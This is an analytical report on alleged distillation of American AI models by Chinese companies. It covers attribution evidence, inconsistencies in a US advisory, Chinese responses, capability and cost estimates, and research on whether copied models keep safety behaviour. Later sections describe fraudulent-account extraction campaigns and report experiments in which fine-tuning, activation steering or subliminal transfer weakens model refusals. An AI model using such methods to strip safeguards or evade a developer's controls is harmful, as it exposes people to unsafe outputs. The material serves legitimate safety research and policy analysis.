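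Anthropic claims high confidence in these attributions, as it does in its September report. It is well placed to know what arrived on its servers, but it keeps the metadata, so outsiders cannot check the link between a user account and an employer or the purpose Anthropic assigns to the traffic. The purpose matters because engineers at an AI company may use Claude for everyday programming, which would breach Anthropic's regional rules without being distillation.

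Shared resellers make attribution harder. One network Anthropic described in February ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. In September, Anthropic reported that Alibaba had moved to a second pool of accounts after losing a first pool of nearly 5,000, and that some accounts in the second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An account's presence in a pool is therefore weak evidence of who sent a particular request. Anthropic would need evidence in the requests themselves, such as the fixed instruction it says Alibaba attached to each one.

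Anthropic and the US agencies name the same main suspects: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and Zhipu. OpenAI has separately accused DeepSeek and people associated with Moonshot. This agreement is some evidence for the accusations, since the companies observe different servers, but it would be stronger if the accusers had worked independently. Anthropic says it gives technical indicators to other AI developers and the authorities, and OpenAI shared its July findings through government channels and the Frontier Model Forum. Some of what the agencies published may therefore repeat the companies' own evidence.

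The accusers also have something to gain. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and used its February statement to argue for controls on chip exports. These interests are a reason to have its logs examined by someone with no stake in the result, though they don't imply that it invented the traffic.

### Dates that do not fit in the joint advisory

In their advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI go further than the companies. Based on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, they call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' model development. They also believe the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

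Its account of DeepSeek is inconsistent with the models' release dates. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, when only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps the one listed as "GPT-4 Mini" existed among the twelve. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, for example, so DeepSeek could not have used its answers to train models it had released by January.

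Some of the listed models are newer than the period the advisory gives, which ends in mid-2025. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September.

A charitable reading is that the later American models could have helped to train some updated versions of V3, since DeepSeek kept that name for updates throughout 2025. DeepSeek also updated R1 in May 2025, but that would not explain how R1 learned from GPT-5. This reading would also still put part of the alleged copying outside the stated dates. The agencies may have merged evidence about several DeepSeek models into one list. If so, the list is weak evidence of which American model trained which Chinese one. This problem has much less effect on the broader claim that DeepSeek collected answers from American models, for which OpenAI and Anthropic have given their own accounts.

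The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models. Someone training on its answers would not need a fraudulent account. Listing it as a source for a "malicious" campaign suggests that the agencies did not consistently separate unauthorised extraction from other uses of American models.

### Kimi K3 and Fable 5

The most disputed allegation concerns Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026 and promised to make open-weight. Six days later, Kratsios wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* quotes him as saying Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling US models and switching between methods of access. The September advisory repeats the charge, stating that Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3.

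Anthropic's own report does not support this. It says that the campaigns Anthropic has attributed since February targeted its Opus-class models, and that the vast majority of the customer requests Moonshot relayed in the ten-day sample went to Opus. It also says that only one of Anthropic's distillation cases involved Fable, and the only attempt on Fable it describes is one that Zhipu abandoned. If a company Anthropic was already accusing had copied its best publicly available model, Anthropic would have had good reason to mention it.

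The two accounts could both be true. Moonshot might have bought transcripts of Fable's answers from a reseller, in which case Anthropic's logs would not show Moonshot as the customer. The government may also have evidence from cloud companies or intelligence work that Anthropic lacks, but neither possibility is evidence of what happened.

The timing also raises doubts about the distillation claims. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, only weeks before K3 appeared, and *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reports that some industry experts doubted it could have been the main source of K3's abilities. A pseudonymous commentator quoted by NDTV claimed, without offering proof, that Moonshot was already evaluating K3 internally in April or May. The short interval counts more against Fable being K3's main source than against Moonshot having used it at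 all, because fine-tuning comes late in training and can take much less time than pre-training. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers pointed to the lack of evidence for the distillation claims, and that some noted K3's technical innovations.

Some evidence came from outside the accusing companies and the government. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* describes a widely shared screenshot in which K3 identified itself as Claude. It also cites a statistical analysis by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, who found that K3 did so in a significant share of its answers.

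A model trained on Claude's answers might well call itself Claude, but so might one trained on public web pages, which contain plenty of text written by Claude. Moonshot had not yet published K3's weights when these reports appeared, so outsiders had to test the model through a hosted service. If Moonshot was passing some requests to Claude at the time, a possibility raised by Anthropic's later allegation, a few of the answers could have come from Claude itself. The name also does not show whether a model learned from Fable, from Opus or from old transcripts.

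OpenAI's July evidence is also inconclusive. The two large bursts of requests came more than a week after K3's release, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that month that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled his company's models. The claim that Moonshot trained on Claude in some form is much better supported than the claim that it trained K3 on Fable 5.

### The replies from China

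Moonshot denied in July that it had created K3 by distillation, Tom's Hardware reports. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to Associated Press questions about the September advisory, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Most of the public defence has come from the Chinese government.

The commerce ministry first replied to the accusations over K3 in July, in a statement translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. A spokesperson said the US accusations had no evidence or legal backing, and credited Chinese companies' progress to years of basic research. The spokesperson also argued that Chinese models came out too soon after American ones for distillation to explain them. That argument has some force for K3 and Fable, but less for the campaigns that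 Anthropic says went on for months against older Opus models.

The ministry responded to the advisory on 9 September, a day after its publication. It called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and accused Washington of seeking a monopoly in computing power. In a long version of the statement, carried in Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*, the ministry also objected to security agencies intervening in commercial disputes. It complained that some US companies put unfairly broad geographic restrictions in their user agreements, and suggested that the distillation charges serve to justify those restrictions. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's AI development to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength".

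Both commerce ministry statements counter that American companies have distilled Chinese models too. But according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry also says that China's open-source models are open to businesses around the world, including American ones. By that account, the American companies were using models that their developers had chosen to share, while the US complaint is about access that American developers had refused.

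The ministry's defence of distillation also does not address Anthropic's more specific allegations. Using stolen payment cards to open accounts would be fraud whatever the account holder did with the answers, and passing customers' data to another company without telling them raises questions largely unrelated to how models are trained. Chinese officials seem to have been more flexible in private. A US official told Reuters that, at talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. They made no firm commitments.

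### Distillation as ordinary practice

The Reuters review, which The Straits Times published in November 2026, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, recruitment notices, and corporate and government records rather than on evidence from the accused companies' competitors. In the research papers, the people who used American models describe their own work.

The reporters found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry. Besides the bilingual examples and the multilingual Qwen material, they found a February 2026 paper by researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several AI agents on a programming problem, then trained a smaller model on those plans so that it could organise such work. Chinese companies have developed software that collects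 answers automatically, and specialist workers prepare the material for training.

This openness supports the ministry's description of distillation as common practice, and it contradicts any blanket denial that Chinese developers have trained on the outputs of American models. But the documented projects are small. The bilingual project's few thousand answers are a tiny fraction of the traffic Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, and a published paper about GPT-4o is not evidence that anyone ran thousands of fraudulent accounts against Claude.

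Reuters found no instruction to companies to distil American models in the documents, but it did find official encouragement of distillation in general. In January 2026, eight Chinese government agencies published a policy for using AI in manufacturing that supports distillation for industrial applications, and Shanghai and Shenzhen have promoted ways of reducing the computing power that models need. This is consistent with the US agencies' belief that Beijing probably knew of the campaigns, but it falls far short of showing that Beijing directed them.

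A US official told Reuters that the US government regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers who built the bilingual data worried that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs.

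Chinese developers seem unsure where the limits are. According to one person familiar with the discussions, they have asked the country's industry regulator in recent months how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection of its output for training.

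## How much capability is copied and what the developer loses

A count of exchanges measures how much text a copier collected, but not how much its model improved. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), that model's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the copier obtains and how much computing power it has for training. The copier's own engineering also matters, and outsiders see only the finished model.

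### The missing comparison

To isolate the teacher's contribution, someone would have to train two versions of the same base model. One version would learn from the teacher's answers, such as Claude's, and the other from the best substitute the company could have found, such as answers from an open-weight model or from paid experts. Both would need the same prompts and the same amount of reinforcement learning afterwards. The tests would have to cover skills the copier did not target as well as those it did, and each version would have to be trained several times because training results vary.

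The choice of substitute makes a large difference. If the second copy got no extra data, the measured benefit of the teacher would include gains that any decent data could have produced. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), whose author works at the AI company Zyphra, argues that experts in China could supply data as good as what Western data brokers sell. On this view, Chinese companies distil mainly because it is far cheaper than organising people to produce the data, so they gain largely time and money.

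Only the accused companies have both the models and the records of what they were trained on. Anthropic could run a rough version of the experiment by training an open-weight model on the exchanges it logged, but it would have to guess which exchanges the copier kept. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News that the gains were "meaningful" and "substantial", though the company could not precisely quantify them.

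Published experiments only partly show how much capability is copied. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* cites a small model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on DeepSeek's 800,000 examples. That gain doesn't show how much other training would have helped. DeepSeek's comparison of two 32-billion-weight models, one trained to imitate R1 and the other trained only with reinforcement learning, is more useful. But the second model had no other model to learn from in place of R1, and neither model combined the two methods, as a company with copied answers probably would.

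### Core of development or a head start

The NSA, CISA and FBI make the strongest claims. They call distillation the core of the six companies' development, and say it significantly shortens development and lowers the cost of training a frontier model. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the cost of data obtained by distillation. The agencies rely on the size of the campaigns, which is weak evidence of how much the companies gained from the answers, though it is good evidence of how much they wanted them.

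The White House had made a more modest claim in an April memo, which said that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" and only appear comparable on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026), who quotes the memo in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this is no longer consistently true, citing the cybersecurity abilities of Zhipu's GLM 5.1. The Reuters report in The Straits Times is closer to the memo, saying that distillation can preserve selected skills in a cheaper system but cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities.

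Nathan Lambert, one of the builders of Olmo, is among the sceptics. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he estimated that the exchanges Anthropic attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax in February came to 150–400 billion tokens. Olmo 3's fine-tuning data had 20 billion, so he thought that many tokens could meaningfully improve post-training, the work done on a model after pre-training. He expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect. Even so, he would not call distillation a crucial factor in the companies' post-training. Answers from a strong teacher sometimes make a student worse, and it takes research to work out why. Most of the computation in reinforcement learning also goes into the student's own attempts, which another model cannot write for it.

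Lambert later argued in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the benefit is shrinking as companies get more of a model's performance from reinforcement learning. He thinks copied answers help most when a model enters a field where it is far behind, such as the research-level physics problems of the CritPt benchmark. He also shares the doubts about Fable 5 as a teacher for Kimi K3 and thinks it probably had no effect. The Zyphra author similarly describes distilled data as mostly a "cold start" that prepares a model for reinforcement learning, which produces the major gains.

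Klein thinks reinforcement learning is what distillation extracts. American companies now use more than half their computing resources for it and related techniques, up from 5% in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times. DeepSeek's experiment partly supports him. Imitation improved the 32-billion-weight model more than reinforcement learning did, but the model still performed worse than its teacher. This suggests that a company far behind the frontier can gain a lot from copied answers, while one that has nearly caught up must do more of the work itself. Lambert and the Zyphra author also have a stake in the argument, because both work for organisations that train on other models' outputs.

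### Estimates in months and in chips

The most specific estimate comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. The leading American companies have roughly 16 times the AI computing power of the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese companies rent abroad. IFP expects this to produce a lead of about 13 months, based on how capabilities have grown with computing power. It estimates that distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months, a figure calibrated partly against DeepSeek's R1 experiments. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that address global problems, compares the effect to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

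The figures are consistent if every doubling of computing power buys the same number of months. Sixteen is four doublings, so a company with *R* times its rival's computing power would lead by

*L* = (13/4) × log₂ *R* = 3.25 × log₂ *R* months.

Multiplying the rival's effective computing power by four cuts *R* from 16 to 4, and the lead from 13 months to 6.5.

Small errors in the inputs change the answer a lot. If Chinese companies had twice as much computing power as IFP counted, perhaps through smuggled chips, *R* would be 8 and the expected lead 9.75 months. Distillation would then need to cut only 3.25 months from that lead to produce the same lag. The calibration is also a generous estimate of distillation's effect, because DeepSeek could train its students on complete traces from its own teacher.

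In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, concludes that the evidence weakly suggests distillation can reduce the computing power needed several-fold. For models trained on R1's answers, the apparent reduction in pre-training was several-fold on a science test but several orders of magnitude on a mathematics test, so a figure from one benchmark can mislead badly. Epoch therefore also looked at broader results. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of the method, so sixfold is an upper bound on distillation's contribution in that case.

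By the formula above, a twofold saving would be worth 3.25 months and a sixfold saving 8.4 months. IFP's figure falls between them, but the range is wide, and savings in tokens may not translate directly into savings in computing power. Epoch guesses that distillation narrows but does not close a tenfold gap in computing power. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft sees an effect similar to IFP's. He told Hindustan Times that China's lag, which the article puts at three to six months, could almost double without distillation.

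### Why a short lag does not settle the matter

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. This comparison uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Epoch has put the average lag of open-weight models from any country behind the best models at about three months, and in 2026 at about four. The two measures cover different groups, since American companies also publish open-weight models and some Chinese models are closed.

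Lags measured in months are noisy because companies release models at irregular intervals. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that two models rarely have exactly the same score, so the measured lag depends on which earlier release you compare against. Release dates can also understate the American lead. ChinaTalk adds two months to Epoch's average because Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before selling them. Lambert thinks Chinese companies' approach to benchmarks makes them look somewhat closer to American companies than they are.

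Followers can also narrow the gap quickly without copying any answers. Epoch's example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came fairly close to its performance within seven months, using limited public information about its design. Knowing that something is possible, and roughly how to do it, saves a lot of searching. Staff who change employers also take ideas with them. ChinaTalk notes that training data and practice tasks get much cheaper a few months after the leading companies buy them.

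*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US think tank, traces the gap between US and Chinese models on Epoch's index. The gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about three in January 2025, when R1 appeared, then grew to about nine by November 2025. In a later comparison, Fable 5 scored 163 points and Kimi K3 scored 158. SCSP cautions that "convergence does not establish causation" and that benchmarks cannot separate China's own progress from gains due to distillation.

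The gap did not simply shrink as reported extraction grew. Most of the narrowing took place before the large campaigns that Anthropic has reported, and the gap widened during a year in which US agencies say several companies were distilling. Extraction may still have had an effect, because earlier copying may have gone unrecorded and American companies may have sped up in 2025.

Chips are another explanation for the short lag. In CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire reports the White House's claim that Moonshot used banned American chips in Thailand, as well as distilled data, to train K3. Anthropic itself attributes the short lag to Chinese companies' talent and their use of loopholes in export controls, along with distillation.

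ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is a rare case of a company giving up distillation. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling any models but ByteDance's own, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. The Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased him as saying that distillation could at best keep narrowing the gap with the leaders and would hardly allow ByteDance to surpass them. Another report said he wanted to avoid angering the White House. Hindustan Times reports that he acknowledged the decision was causing ByteDance to fall behind. Few people are better placed to know, and the admission was awkward, so it is good evidence that distillation had helped, though not of how much.

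In late 2026, American companies made distillation harder and the US government tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies. The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports estimates that Chinese models, now three to six months behind American ones, could fall nine months behind. If they do, it will be difficult to separate the effects of the two changes. Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases because it has less access to chips, while DeepSeek is reportedly struggling with the new obstacles to distillation. The index that Tom's Hardware uses to compare current models also changed its method during this period.

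### What the answers might cost

Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges allow a rough estimate of the price of copying. The example below assumes Anthropic's list prices for Claude Opus 4.6, $25 per million output tokens and $5 per million input tokens, and three different exchange sizes. The first case counts only 4,000 tokens of output. The second adds 10,000 tokens of input, since a programming assistant may send files and earlier steps with each request. The third counts 25,000 tokens of output, the top of Lambert's range for a whole exchange.

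| Assumed tokens per exchange | Total output | Total input | Cost at list price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 output, input ignored | 604 billion | Not counted | $15.1 million |
| 4,000 output, 10,000 input | 604 billion | 1.51 trillion | $22.7 million |
| 25,000 output, 10,000 input | 3.78 trillion | 1.51 trillion | $101.9 million |

A copier may pay much less. The US agencies say Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. But the table leaves out the cost of filtering the answers and training the student.

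Even the second figure is about four times the $5.6 million that DeepSeek quoted for training, and 80,000 Hours says American companies were spending tens of millions on their models at that time. Buying answers on this scale can therefore cost as much as a training run. A copier saves more on the work before the final run, since Epoch finds that AI companies spend most of their computing budgets on experiments. Epoch also expects leading companies to have data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each, and the highest figure in the table is about half a percent of $20 billion.

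If distillation is worth a fourfold increase in chips, the answers cost far less than the extra chips would. Lambert describes them as a shortcut to more computing power, which a company can buy as it goes without committing to a large cluster. That makes them attractive even if his lower estimate of their effect on the final model is right.

### The developer's losses

The American complaints centre on lost lead time. On IFP's figures, the lead over Chinese companies would be about twice as long without distillation. The developer would remain the only seller of the most capable models for longer, and defenders would have more time to prepare before a rival releases comparable dual-use capabilities. Some of the lead might disappear anyway. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that ending distillation would set Chinese companies back only temporarily, and would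 hurt independent ones most because large technology companies have valuable data of their own.

The effect on revenue is less straightforward, because a copier who pays for answers is also a customer. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's new defences might cost it about 5–7% of its revenue. The greater danger is that other customers will move to a cheaper model trained on Claude's answers. So far, the six leading Chinese AI companies together earn only about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. Not all of that is revenue lost by American companies, because many of the customers are in China, where Anthropic does not sell Claude. But a business that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers may stop paying Anthropic without paying a Chinese company instead.

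Copying also reduces the return on post-training. The first developer pays for the many failed attempts that reinforcement learning needs, while a copier can learn from the successful ones. Epoch observes that if competitors could avoid research costs altogether, leading companies would have less reason to do the research. MiniMax and Zhipu still have those costs, and use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs. A developer can protect its investment by keeping its best models for itself or selected customers, but it then loses sales. Lambert doubts that any leading company will soon stop offering an API.

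Fraud costs the developer money whether or not the answers improve anyone's model. SCSP counts about 49,000 fraudulent accounts in Anthropic's disclosures of February and June 2026. An account opened with a stolen card may bring in no money, and a flat-rate subscription shared by a whole team can cost more to serve than it earns. Chips used to answer these requests are also unavailable to other customers, and 80,000 Hours reports that American companies do not have enough chips.

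The hardest loss to measure is the developer's weaker incentive to pay for safety. A developer spends money on classifiers and monitoring and turns away some customers, while a rival that has copied the capability can skip these safeguards and charge less. Testing a model for months before release may also lose the developer sales, but without reducing its lead over copiers much. ChinaTalk points out that copiers cannot train on answers from a model that nobody outside the company can use, so a six-month delay would also set Chinese companies back by roughly six months of new models to learn from. Once the model is on sale, copiers can start collecting its answers, and the developer must keep paying for safeguards for as long as it offers the service.

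## Whether the copy inherits the original's safety behaviour

A copier who asks Claude only for help with programming collects few refusals. The data contains no harmful requests, so training on it neither rewards nor penalizes the student model for refusing them. How the student responds to such requests afterwards depends on how it responded before, and on side effects of the training, which changes weights that the student also uses for everything else.

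These side effects can weaken refusals that the student's developer had already trained into it. Qi and colleagues (2023, cited in Tang and Yen's *Imprinting*, 2026) found that fine-tuning on harmless data can do this. A student can therefore end up unsafe because it never learned the teacher's refusals or because it lost its own, and you can't determine which happened by testing only the finished student.

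### A medical model copied for $12

Jahan and Sun tested the safety of the student they had trained on 25,000 harmless question-and-answer pairs from Meditron-7B. By their estimate, training cost about $12, and it took 16 hours on one GPU. They gave the student, Meditron-7B and the original Llama 3 model the same 50 harmful medical prompts, on subjects such as drug misuse, self-harm and biological weapons. Meta's LLaMA Guard classifier labelled each answer safe or unsafe.

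| Model | Unsafe answers out of 50 | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 43 | 86% | 74–93% |
| Meditron-7B, the teacher | 33 | 66% | 52–78% |
| Llama 3 before the training | 23 | 46% | 33–60% |

The intervals show roughly how far each share might move with another 50 prompts of the same kind. They follow from Wilson's formula for a share *p* of *n* answers, with *z* = 1.96:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

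The student's interval overlaps slightly with the teacher's, but comparing the two prompt by prompt is more precise. Jahan and Sun report that the student and the teacher received different verdicts on ten prompts. The student had ten more unsafe answers overall, so it must have been the unsafe one all ten times. If the two models were equally safe, the chance of such a one-sided result would be 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.2%. By the same reasoning, the student was the unsafe one in 21 of its 22 disagreements with the original Llama. The student was therefore less safe than both models on this kind of prompt.

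It is harder to say why the student's share of unsafe answers rose from 46% to 86%. Meditron, the model it copied, gave unsafe answers to 66% of the prompts, which makes it a poor stand-in for Claude. Copying Meditron perfectly would alone account for half of the rise.

Jahan and Sun's two measures of safety also conflict. By their count, Meditron gave a substantive answer to only 14% of the harmful prompts, yet LLaMA Guard labelled 66% of its answers unsafe. More than half of the answers must therefore have counted as unsafe but not substantive. Perhaps Meditron often mixed a warning with harmful information, but Jahan and Sun don't explain the discrepancy. Llama gave substantive answers to 78% of the prompts before it was trained as the student and to 94% afterwards, so there were few refusals for the training to remove.

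They also ran a larger test on 5,000 prompts, which another model made by paraphrasing harmful prompts about 100 times each. The student gave unsafe answers to 65.3% of these, the teacher to 48.9% and the original Llama to 47.7%. The student again did worst, though the other two were now almost level. Rewordings of the same request are not independent tests, so the set is less informative than its size suggests. An appendix lists 1,736 unsafe answers for the student, or 34.7%, which matches the share of safe answers implied by the main text. The appendix's own breakdown by type of harm adds up to 3,263 unsafe answers, so the 1,736 are probably safe answers labelled as unsafe.

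The most important omission is that Jahan and Sun did not train a second Llama model, as a control, on the same questions with answers from somewhere other than Meditron. Their questions came from public question-and-answer sets, so this would have taken little extra work. They did vary the amount of data. A student trained on 5,000 of Meditron's answers was unsafe on 76% of the 50 prompts, and one trained on 10,000 was unsafe on 86%. Even 1,000 questions from one source produced a student that was unsafe on 68%. This suggests that the training caused the damage and that much of it came early, but it doesn't show that the damage had anything to do with the teacher.

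It is also unclear how much medical skill the student gained, because Jahan and Sun measured how similarly the models wrote, not how often their answers were correct. On one measure of similar meaning, the original Llama was closer to Meditron (0.50) than the student was (0.42). On another, the student was slightly closer (0.35, against 0.32 for the original Llama). Their experiment supports the claim that harmless fine-tuning made this model less safe, but it gives much weaker support to their conclusion that skills transfer and safety does not.

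### Fine-tuning with and without a teacher

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) reports the kind of comparison that the medical experiment lacks. The researchers took three models with 2 to 3 billion weights, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, whose developers had already trained them to refuse harmful requests. They trained one version of each model on about 15,000 harmless instructions and the reference answers supplied with them. They trained a second version on the same data, but took half of the training signal from a larger model in the same family. This second version learned from the larger model's full probabilities, which someone copying a model through a commercial service would not normally have.

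The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each version complied with on two public tests, SORRY-Bench and HarmBench.

| Model and test | Before training | Reference answers only | Reference answers and teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 28.7 | 30.9 |
| Llama, HarmBench | 12.2 | 22.5 | 39.8 |
| Gemma, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 53.2 | 51.4 |
| Gemma, HarmBench | 11.6 | 13.3 | 19.6 |
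| Qwen, SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 41.7 | 41.0 |
| Qwen, HarmBench | 17.7 | 31.9 | 30.8 |

Averaged over the six rows, compliance rose by 11.8 percentage points without a teacher and by 15.5 with one, so about three quarters of the average increase occurred without any distillation. The teacher made a large difference for Llama on HarmBench, a moderate one for Gemma and almost none for Qwen. The rows vary too much for the averages to predict what would happen to another model, but the results suggest that Jahan and Sun's student might have become less safe regardless of who wrote the answers.

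These figures come from training in the chat format, in which special markers separate the user's messages from the model's. Budathoki and colleagues also trained models on the same text without the markers, which seemed to protect their refusals. With a teacher, Gemma's compliance on SORRY-Bench rose by 3 points instead of 35, and Qwen's on HarmBench barely changed, though Llama's on HarmBench still rose by nearly 18 points.

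The protection is weaker than it looks, because the main tests used the chat format for every model. When the researchers removed the markers from the SORRY-Bench prompts as well, the Gemma model trained without markers complied with 41% of them, up from 20% before training. Qwen's rate rose from 45% to 58%, and Llama's from 35% to 51%. Training without the markers seems to have moved some of the damage to a format that the main tests didn't use. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can use either format.

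The researchers also found signs of the damage inside the models. They defined each model's "refusal direction" as the difference between its average internal activations on harmful and harmless prompts. After training in the chat format, the cosine similarity between the new direction and the original was only 0.53 to 0.75, where 1 means no change. Without the chat markers, it stayed at 0.97 or above. The models trained in the chat format had lost part of an internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests, which suggests that the training affected more than the phrases they use to refuse.

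### Refusals taught on purpose

Distillation can also teach a student to refuse if its developer deliberately includes harmful requests in the training data. In a method called deliberative alignment, a reasoning model receives a harmful request and a written safety policy, works out how the policy applies, and refuses. The developer then removes the policy from the prompt and trains the student on the request, the reasoning and the refusal, so that the student learns to reason this way without being given the policy.

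In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) used seven teacher models to train six students, and the students inherited some of the teachers' safety behaviour. They tested this with an automated attack that keeps revising its request until the model complies. The attack succeeded on 68% of requests to an ordinary Qwen model with 7 billion weights, but on only 18% after this training. For a Llama model with 1 billion weights, the success rate fell only from 88% to 68%.

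A safer teacher did not reliably produce a safer student. The larger teachers gave fewer harmful responses, but some students ended up less safe after learning from a larger teacher than from a smaller one. The choice of teacher also affected students' other skills. The largest student, with 14 billion weights, lost about half its score on general tests after learning from a teacher with 1.5 billion.

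Pathmanathan and Huang then sampled eight answers to each harmful request. In many cases where a student had failed on a single try, more than half of its eight answers were safe. The internal activations for its unsafe answers also tended to be closer to those of the student before safety training. When the researchers chose the answer least like that earlier model, successful attacks fell by 28% to 35% on average, depending on the test. The teacher's reasoning had evidently not fully replaced the student's earlier behaviour.

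Training a student model on safety examples from a larger model can make it less safe. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models on SafeChain, an existing set of safe answers and reasoning from a larger teacher. The 4-billion-weight model's harmful-response rate rose from 8% to 41% on one test, StrongREJECT, and fell slightly on another. STAR-1, a different set of teacher-written examples, lowered the same model's rate on all three harmfulness tests. Lee and colleagues think part of the problem is that training on another model's text can shift a student away from its own way of writing.

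Their alternative needs no outside teacher. They tell the student that a request is harmful and that it should refuse. They record its reasoning, keep the responses that a safety classifier accepts, and train the student on those responses with the hint about harm and refusal removed. For a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights, this cut harmful responses from 53% to 29% on HarmBench and from 36% to 10% on StrongREJECT, while its average reasoning score fell by only half a point. A company that has trained a model on Claude's answers could therefore restore some refusals without collecting any from Claude, if its model can still recognise harm.

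Deliberate distillation does not always pass on everything a teacher model does, either. In *SafeSteer* (2026), researchers made a teacher model so cautious that it refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. The student models trained on its safety behaviour did not start refusing harmless requests.

### Traits that the data do not show

A copy can also inherit a trait through training data that seems unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. The trait could be a preference or a tendency to behave harmfully, and the data could be as plain as lists of numbers. According to Tang and Yen, the transfer was reliable mainly when the teacher (the original model) and the student (the copy) came from the same base model.

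A simplified calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose the student begins with certain weights, and the teacher is the same model after a small change Δ in those weights, which gave it the trait. For any input, their outputs then differ by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of rates at which the output changes with each weight. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, with learning rate η, its weights change by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between that step and the teacher's original change is

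Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

This can't be negative, so imitating the teacher never moves the student away from Δ, whatever the input is about. If the student comes from a different base model, its weights don't correspond to the teacher's, and the argument fails. Even with a shared base, you can't work out from one small step how much of the trait the student will pick up.

In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) measured how much a teacher model's reduced tendency to refuse carries over to a model trained on its answers. They suppressed the teacher's refusals by altering its internal activations as it ran, and had it answer 1,000 harmless prompts. They then trained an unaltered copy of the same model on those answers and tested it on 100 harmful requests. They repeated this with several strengths of alteration,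 using Llama-2 and Qwen2.5 models of about 7 billion weights. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses and leaves out the weakest alteration, where the measurements were unreliable.

| Alteration of the teacher | Llama-2 teacher | Llama-2 student | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Mild | 14 | 1 | 23 | 12 |
| Moderate | 45 | 5 | 59 | 25 |
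| Strong | 94 | 25 | 83 | 41 |
| Strongest | 97 | 33 | 92 | 60 |

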